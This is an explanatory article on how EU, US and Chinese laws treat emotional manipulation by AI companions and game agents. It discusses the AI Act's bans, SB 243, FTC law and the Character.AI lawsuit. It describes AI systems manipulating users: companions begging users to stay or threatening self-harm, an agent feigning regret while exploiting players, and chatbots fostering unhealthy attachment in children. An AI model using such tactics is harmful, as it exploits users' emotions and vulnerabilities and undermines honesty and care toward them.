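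The EU AI Act covers techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, so an authority does not have to prove that anyone meant to manipulate users. The European Commission says that a system might learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because people rated it highly for using them. The Act could therefore apply to a chatbot that learned to make guilt appeals, whether or not the chatbot has intentions.

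What the company knew or should have known still matters, so the legal test resembles negligence more than fraud. The Commission exempts incidental manipulative behaviour if the company took suitable precautions. When judging whether harm was likely, authorities should ask whether the company could reasonably have foreseen it.

An authority must also establish that the technique caused the distorted behaviour and that this behaviour caused the harm. The Commission notes that a company may be unable to foresee depression caused by events elsewhere in a user's life.

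#### Children and other vulnerable people

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act prohibits AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban also depends on material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but an authority need not show that the system appreciably impaired a person's ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission's examples include a system that simulates human emotional responses when interacting with children and encourages unhealthy attachment.

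Loneliness does not count as a vulnerability under this provision, because anyone can experience it. A companion app that exploited a lonely adult could still break the general ban, but the authority would have to meet that ban's stricter test. The extra protection therefore does not cover lonely people as a group, although companion apps have a commercial reason to target them.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two more prohibitions to Article 5, covering AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent. These prohibitions have applied since 2 December 2026. The regulation did not change the two bans on manipulation and exploitation.

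### Recognising emotion and displaying it

The AI Act's separate rules on emotion recognition cover what a system infers about the user, not what it displays. The Act defines these systems as ones that identify or infer emotions or intentions from biometric data (Technology's Legal Edge, *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace*, 2025). A companion that infers emotions from a user's face through a camera would normally qualify, but one that infers sadness from typed messages would not, because text is not biometric data (Lewis Silkin, *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices*, 2025).

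Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act, quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, prohibits AI that infers emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer could not normally use a negotiation-training program that reads trainees' emotions from their faces, but this rule would not stop the program from showing trainees an angry face.

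Elsewhere, emotion recognition is generally legal but must meet extra requirements because it is classed as a high-risk use of AI. The European Union has postponed those requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

#### What companies must disclose

The disclosure duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, companies that provide chatbots must ensure that people know from the start of the first interaction that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The later deadline of 2 December 2026 applied only to machine-readable marks on the output of systems already on the market.

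Anyone who uses an emotion recognition system professionally must tell people that it is operating, but need not say why. A user might therefore learn that an AI companion is reading their mood through a camera, but not that it uses this information to choose the best moment to plead with them.

National authorities enforce most of these duties, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The EU's AI Office supervises chatbots made by the same company or group as the general-purpose model they run on. ChatGPT, when used as a romantic partner, may therefore have a different regulator from a companion app that runs on another company's model.

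### American rules

California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers chatbots that give humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated interactions. A company must clearly disclose that its chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human. The company must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

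SB 243 does not prohibit a chatbot from pleading with an adult to stay. An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to take steps to prevent chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging greater use. Legislators removed that requirement, which came closer to covering the farewell tactics in De Freitas and colleagues' audit than anything in the final law.

New York's law on AI companions has applied since 5 November 2025. Companies must tell users that the companion is not human at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. They must also have a procedure for detecting and responding to users' suicidal thoughts. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. In a 15-minute conversation like those in the farewell experiment, a user would see only the opening notice.

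The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices under a much older law, the FTC Act. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Under long-standing FTC policy, a small loss to each of many people can be a substantial injury.

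### China's rules on humanlike AI

Five Chinese government agencies published the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services on 10 April 2026, and the measures took effect on 15 July, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026). Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists users' emotional dependence among the growing risks of these services. IAPP's *China's new AI rules* notes that earlier Chinese rules focused on content, algorithms and data, and offered little guidance on humanlike AI.

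China's December 2025 draft rules on AI companions addressed emotional influence more directly than EU or American laws do. They prohibited emotional manipulation and required companion services to give users an easy way to leave and not obstruct them. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* explains that the draft mainly covered services offered to the public in mainland China, not products for users overseas. Only the final text has legal force, so the draft shows what worried the regulator but not whether a particular plea for a user to stay is illegal.

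Separate Chinese measures from March 2026 require organisations to set up ethics committees for AI work that may pose ethical risks, according to Latham & Watkins. Some high-risk work that affects people's behaviour, emotions or health also needs expert review. Reviewers could therefore scrutinise emotional design without proof that it had harmed a particular user.

### Enforcement so far

National authorities have been able to enforce the EU prohibitions since 2 August 2025. In early 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* (2026) reported that no authority had announced any action under them, so nobody had tested in practice how much emotional influence counts as material distortion.

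Regulators have mostly acted against companion apps under laws that don't specifically address emotional influence. Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's developer €5 million in 2025 for processing personal data without a proper legal basis and failing to check users' ages. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies to answer questions about their companion chatbots, including how they make money from engagement, but did not accuse them of wrongdoing.

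In the best-known American lawsuit bearing on emotional influence by AI, a mother sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot character, died by suicide. She argued that the product's design had encouraged his dependence. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no trial decided whether the chatbot's emotional displays had caused his death.

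### A game agent that shows false regret

Suppose a company runs a game for real money. Its agent exploits a player, looks sorry and then exploits the player again, leaving the player €5 worse off.

De Melo and Terada's scripted agent would probably fall outside the AI Act, because the Act's preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people. An agent that had learned when to look sorry would be more likely to count as an AI system.

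Even then, causation would be hard to prove. A player would need evidence that an honest or neutral face would have led to a different choice and saved them money, but in de Melo and Terada's experiment, the extortionist's displays had no detectable effect on players' choices. In negotiation, people who were told that they faced a program conceded hardly more to an angry face than to a neutral one. An agent's displays may therefore have little provable effect once a company has disclosed that the agent is AI.

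A loss of €5 would also fall well short of significant harm. The European Commission accepts that the number of people affected is relevant, but says the effect on individuals must always be significant. On that reading, a million players losing €5 each would not add up to a violation, even though the company would gain €5 million.

Ordinary consumer law suits this case better. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a purchasing decision they otherwise would not. It does not require significant harm, and it applies whether or not a company uses AI, according to the European Commission's text of Recital 29. The player would still have to connect the false regret to a purchase or payment. In the United States, the FTC could count the losses together, but it would also need evidence that the regret misled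 people or caused the losses.

Laws on companion chatbots would be little help. SB 243 excludes video game characters that discuss only the game, as well as chatbots used only for customer service. New York's law covers systems designed to simulate a sustained relationship, and a single negotiation does not simulate one.

### A companion that begs a user to stay

An AI companion that answers a goodbye with "Please don't leave, I need you!" more obviously uses a manipulative technique. Under the AI Act, it does not matter whether the user recognizes the manipulation or whether the company planned it. The other elements of the Act's ban on manipulation are harder to establish.

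If such a plea delayed a user by 26 seconds every day, the average in the farewell experiment, the user would lose about 2.6 hours a year. An authority could hardly call that significant harm, or treat a half-minute delay as an appreciable loss of free choice. The same harm threshold applies to interface design tricks known as "dark patterns". Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains that the Commission regards them as an example of manipulative or deceptive techniques when they are likely to cause significant harm.

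A case based on dependence would be stronger. Under the Act, harm can accumulate over time, so an authority could consider a user who had lost sleep, money or friendships after months of pleas from a companion. But it would have to separate the effect of the pleas from the effects of the user's earlier loneliness and of everything else they liked about the companion. The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues would not settle the question, because it did not test pleas or long-term use.

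The ban in Article 5(1)(a) can fail to cover even a cruel display, because it requires harm that results from distorted behaviour. The woman whose Character.AI companion threatened to kill itself was badly frightened, but she still left, and her distress came directly from the threat. An authority would have a stronger case arguing that such threats are likely to keep other users in a harmful relationship. The law allows it to make that argument before anyone is seriously hurt.

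If the user were a child, the case would be easier to make, because Article 5(1)(b) does not require that the user's ability to make an informed decision be impaired, and the European Commission recommends particular caution. A company would also find it harder to claim that it could not have foreseen the problem if a published audit had already found manipulative replies in its app.

The company could let its chatbot beg without breaking California's or New York's companion law, but it would have to follow its crisis procedure if the user responded by expressing suicidal thoughts. SB 243 provides minimum damages of $1,000 only for violations of that law, so a user could not recover them for the plea alone. The FTC could try to show that the plea was unfair or deceptive, but it would again need evidence of injury or of a misled consumer.

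### Objections that the rules reach too far

The main American objections concern access and free speech. In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or certain other harms. Newsom argued that such broad restrictions might unintentionally ban minors from using these products. A language model can produce almost any sentence, so a company could struggle to show that its chatbot was not foreseeably capable of encouraging harm.

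In the Florida case, Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's words and users' right to receive them. This argument would be stronger against a law banning particular emotional phrases than against one requiring a notice or a working exit button. A ban on "I'll miss you" would also apply to a companion chatbot that said it once and then let the user leave.

SB 243's definition may cover products that nobody designed as companions, because a general-purpose assistant can meet someone's social needs if that person chooses to use it as a friend. But a definition limited to products sold as companions would exclude the general-purpose chatbots that some of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees had romantic relationships with.
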